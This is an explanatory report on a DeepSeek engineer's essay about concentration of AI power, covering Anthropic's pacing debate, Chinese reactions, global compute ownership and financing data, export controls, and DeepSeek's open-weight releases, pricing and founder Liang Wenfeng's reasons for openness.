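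Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the companies can restrain themselves. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to their supervisors only under threat of government punishment, and evaluators invited in by a company have no such power.

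Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by then. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wrote that Anthropic could do more to move other companies towards safer practices if it led the field. He acknowledged that leading also speeds the field up. Anyone who shares Liu's distrust will notice that this theory of safety gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead.

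Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei's plan to slow down only by the length of the American lead over China allows far too little time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the lead is nowhere near that long. He wants an early pause and a serious attempt at a deal with China. If safety does need that long, Amodei's plan cannot provide enough time, however honest his motives.

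### How Chinese readers received Liu's essay

According to Zhang, comments on Zhihu, the social network Xiaohongshu and the essay itself were overwhelmingly supportive. Readers praised DeepSeek for its commitment to an "inclusive vision", dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism and called Anthropic "techno-fascist". People who comment on a viral post are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers, but Huxiu, the technology site 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai also covered the essay sympathetically.

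Hostility to Anthropic was public before either essay appeared. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had become a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". It cited the company's success, including a claim that 39% of developers worldwide use its programming tool, Claude Code. It also repeated an accusation by China's industry ministry that the tool could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent, and mentioned growing doubts among American intellectuals about monopoly by technology giants. Liu wrote two weeks later, so his readers could already have seen Anthropic as a threat without the pacing debate.

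Amodei's essay then drew an official-sounding rebuke. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) relayed coverage by the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* of the measures he wanted against China.

### Why Chinese engineers came to distrust Anthropic

Zhang attributes the mood among engineers to disappointment. They had long believed that they and their American colleagues shared technological ideals and a practical approach to business. Now they were discovering that some of those colleagues saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

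Zhang distinguishes them from political analysts in Beijing, who expect to find business interests or a coordinated plot against China behind American statements. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she explained Amodei's outlook to a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. Amodei believes that democracies are better than dictatorships and that AI will multiply national power, so he wants democracies to dominate AI. The attendee found this almost too simple to be the whole explanation. Zhang thinks Chinese readers often miss how sincerely Americans hold such beliefs.

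Sincerity may not reassure them, because the policies affect them directly. Chhabra told senators that in September 2025 Anthropic had barred access from restricted regions such as China, and by companies anywhere whose majority owners are based there. An engineer at such a company can't legitimately buy Claude. Liu did not cite this rule, but it is a stronger reason for his distrust than any in his essay.

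The US government has also cut off access. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes a 12 June order in which the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order shows that users abroad can lose a closed model even when its owner wants to keep selling it. It is little evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because the government made the decision.

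### American critics and the companies' silence

Liu had some unintended support from American writers, although they were arguing with Amodei and not about DeepSeek. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief listed concentration of power among the predictable objections to Anthropic's position on open-weight models, in an issue that also discussed the July statement on pacing. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and quoted him calling his own position on China "hawkish".

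Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A better model does not by itself produce drones, which also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. He also warns that a large American lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. If China's leaders believed American companies were about to reach AGI, they might move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent.

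None of the three companies seems to have publicly backed Liu or disputed what he wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI.

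## How concentrated are advanced AI and the resources behind it?

Liu feared a world in which a few technology companies control most resources, but he gave no figures. A few companies already control most of the world's AI chips. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into building AI. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies Liu named, are not among the five because they rent nearly all the chips they use.

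### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second counts as two H100s. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The company figures below come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), and the Chinese share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

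| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 5 million | 24% |

These are estimates based on chip makers' revenue, analysts' reports and company statements. A newsletter from Epoch AI put the five American companies' share at about two-thirds, not 71%, but also showed it rising. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate is that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, which would be about half a percent of the world total.

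Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, had earlier compiled data on about 500 large AI computers. The United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. That 15% isn't directly comparable with the 5% in the table, because Pilz and colleagues counted machines by location and covered only 10–20% of world capacity, while the newer figures are for chips grouped by their owner's nationality. China's share has fallen on the newer measure too, but not necessarily by two-thirds.

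The older data show a clearer shift toward company ownership. Companies owned 40% of the computing power in the sample in 2019 and 80% by 2025. In 2019 the most powerful AI computer belonged to the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with more than 50 times the performance and about $7 billion worth of hardware. Most universities and governments can no longer build machines that rival those of industry.

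### Who uses them?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published five days before Liu's essay, estimates how much computing power the leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. OpenAI used the most, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory with 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) with 0.6 million. Anthropic alone was using about as much as all Chinese companies owned in total.

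Even so, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

The "yet" in the title refers to a simple calculation. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs grows fourfold each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 20% × (4/3)⁵, or 84%, after five years. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The computing power of newly sold chips was growing about 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. So the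 two companies were still outgrowing the industry, although their share will eventually stop rising if chip factories can't keep up or other buyers outbid them.

Renting makes both companies dependent on their suppliers. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google, while OpenAI's are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Anthropic has also agreed to pay a direct competitor up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus's first site and part of its second. Carmi Levy, an analyst quoted by Network World, warns that the big cloud companies can influence "pricing, terms, and availability" when customers have nowhere else to go. Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced this risk somewhat by using several suppliers.

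### How much depends on Nvidia?

Fewer companies make AI chips than own them. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the computing power shipped by the five main sellers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google's chips made up 22%, AMD's and Amazon's about 5% each, and Huawei's 3%.

Nvidia's sales are also concentrated among a few customers. Its five largest accounted for slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to company figures cited by Epoch AI. By August, data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion quarterly revenue, and Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies still bought the larger share.

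Google is the main alternative to Nvidia. It designs its own chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom, which shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. In its study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or nearly 6 million in an average quarter. Google's output is therefore about a third of Nvidia's, the same share as at the end of 2025, because Nvidia's output has grown too.

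Nvidia in turn relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its most advanced chips. An AI developer can switch between cloud companies more easily than the cloud companies can replace Nvidia, and Nvidia has almost no alternative to TSMC.

### What do US export controls do?

The United States restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and of the most advanced machines for making them. The chip restrictions have immediate effects, and the machine restrictions limit what China can build for itself.

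Epoch AI examines the second effect at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Without the newest lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly. In 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips, each about a seventh as powerful as one of Nvidia's, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, will therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

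Individual data centres show the same gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its cost at an estimated $6.4 billion, so a lack of money is not China's only problem.

People disagree about what the controls have achieved. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire says he thinks they helped the United States gain a lead of about seven months, and that closing the loopholes could extend it to years. He points out that DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer its larger V4 model to most customers. US officials also say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. If so, the controls can be evaded, but the smuggling also suggests that DeepSeek had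 no good Chinese substitute.

Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, argue that the controls backfired. Chinese companies couldn't get unlimited chips, so they designed models that needed fewer. They also released the models openly, which let cloud companies abroad pay much of the cost of running them. This is compatible with McGuire's account, because a shortage can both slow a company down and lead it to economise. But it makes the controls' effect on concentration less clear. They keep most computing power in American hands, but if Shao and Graylin are right, they have also encouraged the cheap open models that compete with American companies.

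Looser export controls would quickly change China's position. In April, Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Selling China three million H200s in 2026 would supply more computing power than China could make at home until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It would also roughly quadruple the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's total sales are so large that even with those three million chips and Huawei's entire 2026 output, Chinese companies would own at most about 11% of the world's AI computing power.

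### Who can pay for it?

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year. By August, Shao and Graylin put the figure at $1 trillion for a slightly different group, the seven technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven. This money pays for buildings, power contracts and other business as well as chips. Still, AI investment worldwide was approaching 1% of the world's annual output.

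A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts available at the end of 2025 and has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Ten more gigawatts would cost $380 billion at that price.

A company doesn't need to have the whole sum itself, as Anthropic has shown. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how it financed the plan. For the chips, a company created for this one deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors, buy Google's TPU systems in stages and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors, and Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Developers borrowed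 another $15.2 billion for the data centres, with similar support from Google.

The interest rates give some idea of what that support was worth. Investors asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee, and 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, which was $24 billion. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Some of the difference reflects the order in which investors get their money back, so Broadcom's guarantee was valuable but worth less than that.

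Both sides of the argument about concentration can cite this. A company founded in 2021 could borrow tens of billions of dollars, so the incumbents haven't shut newcomers out of the capital market. But it got most of the money with help from two large suppliers that profit when it buys more chips. A newcomer without such a partner would pay more for a loan, if it could get one at all.

According to Epoch AI, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

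Chinese companies work on a much smaller scale. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were together bringing in revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI, roughly $10 billion a year, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute in three months. Lenders and shareholders consider revenue when deciding how much to risk, so the gap probably also limits how much the Chinese companies can raise.

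### What does it cost to train a frontier model?

The cost of a training run depends on how many operations it needs and what the chips cost per hour. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. In March 2025, Colossus could perform at most 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At an assumed 40% of that speed, it would have finished the run in 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. Renting its 200,000 chips for that long at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost a little over $8 million.

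V4.1-Flash is designed to be cheap. A run with a hundred times as many operations would take 58 days on the same machine and cost more than $800 million.

Neither figure includes the many smaller models that researchers train before the final run to find out which designs and data work. Most of these experiments fail. In 2024 OpenAI used more of its research compute on such experiments than on the final training of its models. In 2025 it reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing power and used about half of that power for research and training. A rival trying to match OpenAI that year would therefore have needed a research budget closer to $8 billion than to the cost of a single run.

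Open publication lowers this barrier a little, because a company that reads about a successful design can skip some of the failures. It would still need the chips for its own final run.

### Can ordinary people use the best models?

Liu worried that a tiny minority would have the best AI and most people only a feeble one. This was briefly close to the truth in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected users. The Council on Foreign Relations described the model as a significant advance on earlier ones. Anthropic restricted access for safety reasons, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

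The restriction did not apply to every strong model that followed. In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's work. Both were on sale to the public. But a company can still keep a stronger model for itself, and outsiders then cannot measure how far behind they are.

Some people can't buy the best models at any price. Anthropic's ban alone shuts out more than a billion people in China, and the Commerce Department's June order shut out customers in other countries too. These exclusions depend on nationality and politics, not income, so cheaper AI would not lift them.

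For those who are allowed to buy, prices for capable models have dropped sharply. Shao and Graylin compare OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with the summer 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored one point lower on an independent index. A task that cost $1 on Luna before OpenAI cut its price by 80% cost 20 cents afterwards, and about 8 cents on V4 Flash. But both are among their makers' cheaper models, and prices for the best models can move differently. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 as demand for AI agents grew.

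Around one billion people use OpenAI's products, and ChatGPT has a free version, so using AI for ordinary questions and homework doesn't seem limited to a tiny minority. But free users get limited computing power, and running an agent for hours on a difficult problem takes far more than producing a short answer.

There may not be enough chips to give everyone a frontier-model agent. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million of these agents at once. That is one agent for every 48 to 250 people, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. People could take turns, and the same hardware could run billions of agents using efficient open models. But when the strongest models are scarce, their owners have to decide who gets to use them.

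OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices outsiders would pay. Few customers could match that, even with access to the same model. This is perhaps the best evidence for Liu's second step, because it shows a company using its own AI on a scale it doesn't offer to the public for free.

### How can concentration be measured?

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal-sized companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so a market with one giant and several small rivals scores higher than one with the same number of equal-sized companies.

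The calculation below covers one market, the computing power that the five leading American AI developers were using in December 2025. The shares come from Epoch AI's middle estimates.

| Developer | Share of the five companies' total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 807 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 666 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 376 |
| Meta | 16.3% | 266 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 100 |
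| **Index** | | **2,215** |

An index of 2,215 means the market is as concentrated as one with about 4.5 companies of equal size (10,000 divided by 2,215). US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. But any market with only five companies scores at least 2,000, so counting only five guaranteed this result. If the five held 80% of a larger market and many tiny companies shared the rest, the index would fall to about 1,400.

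Other ways of drawing the market give very different results:

| Market | Approximate index |
|---|---|
| AI chips shipped by the five main sellers, late 2025 | 4,800 |
| Revenue of 34 AI startups, 2026 | at least 4,000 |
| Computing power used by five American developers, end of 2025 | 2,200 |
| AI computing power owned worldwide, end of 2025 | 1,200 to 1,400 |

The revenue figure comes from The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, which reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the startups' revenue. Two equal shares of 44.5% give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,960, and any other split gives a higher one. The figure excludes Google and Meta because they aren't startups, so it overstates concentration in the market where customers choose a model.

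The index also treats companies as independent, but in AI they often aren't. Google rents chips to Anthropic, guarantees part of its data-centre debt and takes a share of its revenue, while selling models that compete with Claude. Counting Google DeepMind and Anthropic as one company would raise the index for the five developers from 2,215 to about 3,200, but it would overstate concentration because the two compete for customers. Still, Google has less reason to undercut Anthropic than an unconnected company would, because it earns money when Anthropic succeeds.

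### Few firms, one country or one monopolist?

The data strongly support the claim that a few firms control the resources behind AI. Five companies own most of the chips, and one company makes most of them. Developing a frontier model costs billions of dollars a year, which keeps the number of developers small. Liu was right that control is concentrated, but neither of the two companies he distrusted is among the five with the most chips.

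The claim that *one country* dominates is true of chips and money, but not of capable models. The five American owners have more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, even without SpaceX, CoreWeave and other American companies. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have built strong models with China's small share of the chips. American dominance still matters for access, because one government has legal power over nearly all the companies with the most computing power. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, customers abroad could not have been sure that another American company would be free to serve them.

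The figures show several leading companies rather than one monopolist. Google owns the most chips. OpenAI probably used the most computing power in 2025, although its lead over Google DeepMind was smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Anthropic has since passed OpenAI in revenue. Nvidia comes closest to a monopoly, but in chips, whereas Liu was worried about who would control the best AI.

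The engineer fears that Anthropic might hold the most advanced AI forever, but for that to happen it would have to pull away from all its competitors. It is growing fast enough to take the lead in compute. If its computing power kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, in line with their spending, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in the spring of 2027, though it would still be renting many of its chips from Google.

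## How does DeepSeek release its models, and why?

DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and it sells access to them for much less than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their best ones. It doesn't release the training data or the full training code. Liu thought these releases might pull the world back a little from *2077*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and another of its engineers have given different reasons, and the company also has commercial reasons that its staff seldom mention.

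### From R1 to V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous abroad, on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning that it wrote out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek published the model's parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. All the models in the table carry the same licence.

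| Model | Release | Parameters | Active per token | DeepSeek's launch price per million tokens (new input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | $0.55 / $2.19 |
| V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | $1.74 / $3.48 |
| V4-Flash | 24 April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | $0.14 / $0.28 |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | $0.15 / $0.60, double at peak hours |
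| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | unchanged |

DeepSeek lists six smaller releases between R1 and V4. It released previews of V4 Flash and V4 Pro in April, then the finished Flash on 31 July and the finished Pro on 13 August. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the finished Flash had the same design and size as its preview, and DeepSeek redid only the last stage of training. The finished Flash beat the Pro preview by a wide margin on agent tasks, even though Pro is more than five times as large.

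DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model of a new family. On the day of the model's release, the company announced that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Users objected, and DeepSeek kept V4-Pro on sale. By mid-November, the change log had no entry for a V4.1-Pro.

DeepSeek stopped selling V4-Flash less than six weeks after finishing it. Unlike customers of a closed company that withdraws a model, anyone who had built a product around V4-Flash could still run a downloaded copy or buy the model from another seller.

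The October update changed the parameters of V4.1-Flash but not its design. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 31.2 to 42.3. DeepSeek also promises "shorter outputs", according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). Customers pay by the token, so shorter answers lower their bills even when the price per token stays the same.

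### Opening the software

In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek began publishing programs it used to train and run its models. FlashMLA contained attention kernels, the kind of code Liu writes. DeepGEMM contained kernels for multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a model. DeepEP moved data between chips that held different parts of a model. DeepSeek also published a file system and tools for dividing work evenly among chips.

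On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek went further and published DeepInfer, the system that runs its own commercial service. Such a program takes requests from thousands of users and decides which chip handles each one, and when. It saves money mainly by grouping requests. A chip must fetch parameters from memory before it can write a token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. If a fetch takes 20 milliseconds, a chip serving one user writes 50 tokens a second. If the chip uses each fetch for 100 users at once, it can write up to 5,000 tokens a second for almost the same cost. The program has to form these groups without making anyone wait too long or running out of memory.

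Free programs for this job already existed, and the best known are vLLM and SGLang. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a newsletter on open models, that DeepInfer is probably far more efficient than either for DeepSeek's models. They add that top AI companies have long had better tools of this sort than the public, and that DeepSeek is the first they have seen share its own. Other companies that sell access to DeepSeek's models can now use DeepInfer to cut prices or keep more profit.

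### What DeepSeek keeps back

The table covers V4 and V4.1-Flash.

| Material | Available to the public? |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Yes |
| Permission to modify and resell them | Yes, under the MIT licence |
| Code for running the model | Yes |
| Attention kernels | Yes, in FlashMLA |
| Technical report on design and training | Yes |
| Training data | No |
| Full training code | No |

Both are therefore open-weight models, not open source in the strict sense.

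Some other companies release more. Brand and Lambert report that Nvidia publishes the vast majority of the data behind its Nemotron models. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, released some of the practice tasks it had used to train its latest model. DeepSeek also keeps a large part of its business closed. Since October it has sold access to its search engine, which covers hundreds of billions of web pages. DeepSeek describes this in its change log as "opening up" the search service, but customers can only send queries.

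American AI companies and the White House accuse DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The missing training data would help to settle this dispute, but withholding them proves little, since most large developers do the same, often to avoid copyright claims or to keep an advantage. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that DeepSeek's report on V4 also doesn't name the chips used in training, though its report on V3, the model before R1, did. DeepSeek has not confirmed the American claims about distillation or smuggled Nvidia chips.

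### How the prices stay low

As a hypothetical example, a company's programming agent might in one month reread a billion tokens of files and instructions it has sent before, read 100 million new tokens and write 20 million.

DeepSeek saves computation first by using few active parameters. V4.1-Flash is a mixture of experts, a model whose layers are divided into many small parts called experts. According to the vLLM project's page on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, each layer has 384 experts, and a router picks six of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. The model also has two halves of 20 layers each, and a prompt passes through only the first half, so reading takes half as many active parameters as writing.

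At two operations per active parameter, the 100 million new tokens need 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and the 20 million written ones need 6.4 × 10¹⁷, for a total of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The job would need 59 times as many operations if the model used all 552 billion parameters for every token, and about five times as many with V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash needs 28% fewer operations than V4-Flash, although it is almost twice as large.

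The billion repeated tokens cost very little. After reading a text once, the model keeps a compressed form of the keys and values that attention needs, and DeepSeek stores it on disk. When the same text comes in again, the model loads it and skips most of the work. At 890 bytes per token, the main store for a 500,000-token collection of code takes up 445 megabytes. DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of its normal input price for text it has stored.

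Kernels such as Liu's then determine how much of the theoretical saving the chips achieve in practice.

### The same job at DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic

Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, compared DeepSeek's prices with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the day V4.1-Flash came out. DeepSeek did not change its prices for the October update. The table applies these prices and two earlier DeepSeek prices to the invented job. All DeepSeek's prices since 16 August are for off-peak hours.

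| Model | Repeated input | New input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 16 August 2026 | $2.80 | $14.00 | $5.60 | $22.40 |
| V4-Flash, from 16 August | $7.00 | $22.00 | $13.20 | $42.20 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September | $3.00 | $15.00 | $12.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | $400 | $400 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Claude Opus 5, September | $500 | $500 | $500 | $1,500 |

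The job costs 40 times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol as on V4.1-Flash, and 50 times as much on Claude Opus 5. Those multiples fall to 20 and 25 during DeepSeek's peak hours, which are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays. A company in New York therefore pays the low rate throughout its working day.

Equal numbers of tokens don't guarantee equal work, because one model may need more tokens for the same task or fail more often. At $60 an hour, an engineer who spent about 20 extra hours a month correcting V4.1-Flash would use up the saving over GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's published test results put its model ahead of both closed models, but Franzen found that early outside tests gave more support to the claim that it was better value for money than to the claim that it was more capable. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both selling stronger models.

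Liu asked for AI that is both open and cheap, but an open model is not always cheaper than a closed one. In September, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, cost $0.20 per million new input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The new input and the output in the example would cost $44 on Luna, compared with $27 on V4.1-Flash off-peak and $54 at peak. Luna was therefore cheaper during peak hours, which cover part of the Chinese working day.

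### Do DeepSeek's prices keep falling?

DeepSeek presented V4.1-Flash as a price cut, and it was cheaper than V4-Flash had been the week before. But DeepSeek had raised its prices sharply in August. Before that, V4-Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens, less than half of V4.1-Flash's current off-peak price, though V4.1-Flash is a better model.

The price of V4-Pro changed even more. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, recorded an output price of $3.48 per million tokens when the model launched in April. DeepSeek cut this to $0.87, a quarter of the original. After the August increase, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed output at $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak.

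An open licence gives customers some protection against such increases because DeepSeek has to compete with other companies that sell the same model. On 8 October, the comparison site ModelIndex listed 31 sellers in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). One of them, Morph, would have charged about $21 for the invented job, almost a third less than DeepSeek. Anthropic's customers can buy Claude through several cloud companies, but Anthropic decides which ones may sell it.

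### Are subsidies paying for it?

McGuire argued in April that Chinese government subsidies probably helped keep DeepSeek's prices low, and that distillation had saved it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research. Both would mainly lower the cost of developing a model, though subsidised chips or electricity could also lower the cost of running it.

The other sellers' prices suggest that V4.1-Flash is cheap to run. A Chinese subsidy to DeepSeek wouldn't cover Morph's costs, although Morph may be selling at a loss to attract customers. Brand and Lambert also cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek makes a gross margin of up to 90% when it sells tokens using DeepInfer. At a 90% margin, output that sells for 60 cents costs 6 cents to produce. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, which leaves out research, training and most salaries.

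A 90% margin would be hard to reconcile with Liang's statement in 2024 that DeepSeek set its price slightly above its costs, neither subsidising its prices nor taking excessive profits. He may have counted research among the costs, or the cost of running models may have fallen much faster than prices since then.

### Liang's reasons for openness

Liang first explained his plans in an interview with Yu (2023), *The Madness of High-Flyer*, for the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves. It took place in May 2023, the month his hedge fund, High-Flyer, named its new AI company DeepSeek. Liang wanted to publish most of DeepSeek's results so that even the maker of a small app could use large models cheaply, and so that the technology would not be monopolised "in the hands of a few people and companies". Liang, the founder of Liu's employer, had used the word "monopoly" more than three years before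 reporters added it to Liu's essay.

In the same answer, Liang said that publishing could be compatible with making money, but he didn't explain how. He doubted that anyone could justify basic research commercially, because the returns were too low. He did it mainly out of curiosity, and he compared buying thousands of chips to a family buying a piano because they can afford one and want to play.

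Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024. DeepSeek had just started a price war in China by charging 1 yuan per million input tokens for its V2 model, and ByteDance, Alibaba and others had cut their prices. Liang said the price war had surprised him and that winning customers was not his main purpose. He said he had lowered the price because DeepSeek's costs had fallen and because he thought AI should be "accessible and affordable to everyone". Liu asked for almost exactly the same thing two years later.

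Yu asked what would stop competitors from copying a company that published its inventions. Liang answered that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology changes this fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not kept others from catching up. Competitors couldn't copy a team that knew how to make the next invention, so he thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. Publishing also earned the company respect, and engineers enjoyed seeing others build on their work. He called openness more a matter of culture than of business.

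He also had a national reason. Chinese companies had spent thirty years applying other people's inventions, he said, and should begin to contribute their own. Chinese chip makers struggled partly because they learned about new techniques second-hand. If a Chinese developer worked at the frontier and shared what it found, the companies around it would benefit. Asked whether he would follow OpenAI and the French company Mistral in moving from open to closed release, he said, "We will not change to closed source."

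Liu's career supports the point about talent. He enjoyed beating Nvidia's kernels publicly and under his own name, and he said he chose DeepSeek partly because it might help prevent the *2077* outcome. A closed company would have found it harder to offer him either the public credit or the chance to help prevent that outcome. But one engineer is little evidence for a general rule, and money came first among the reasons he gave for turning down a doctorate.

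The claim that a company loses nothing by publishing is harder to accept. Liang said in the same interview that copying even a technology with no secrets takes time and money. By that reasoning, a company that keeps an invention to itself gains at least a few months' lead, which matters in a field where models go out of date within a year.

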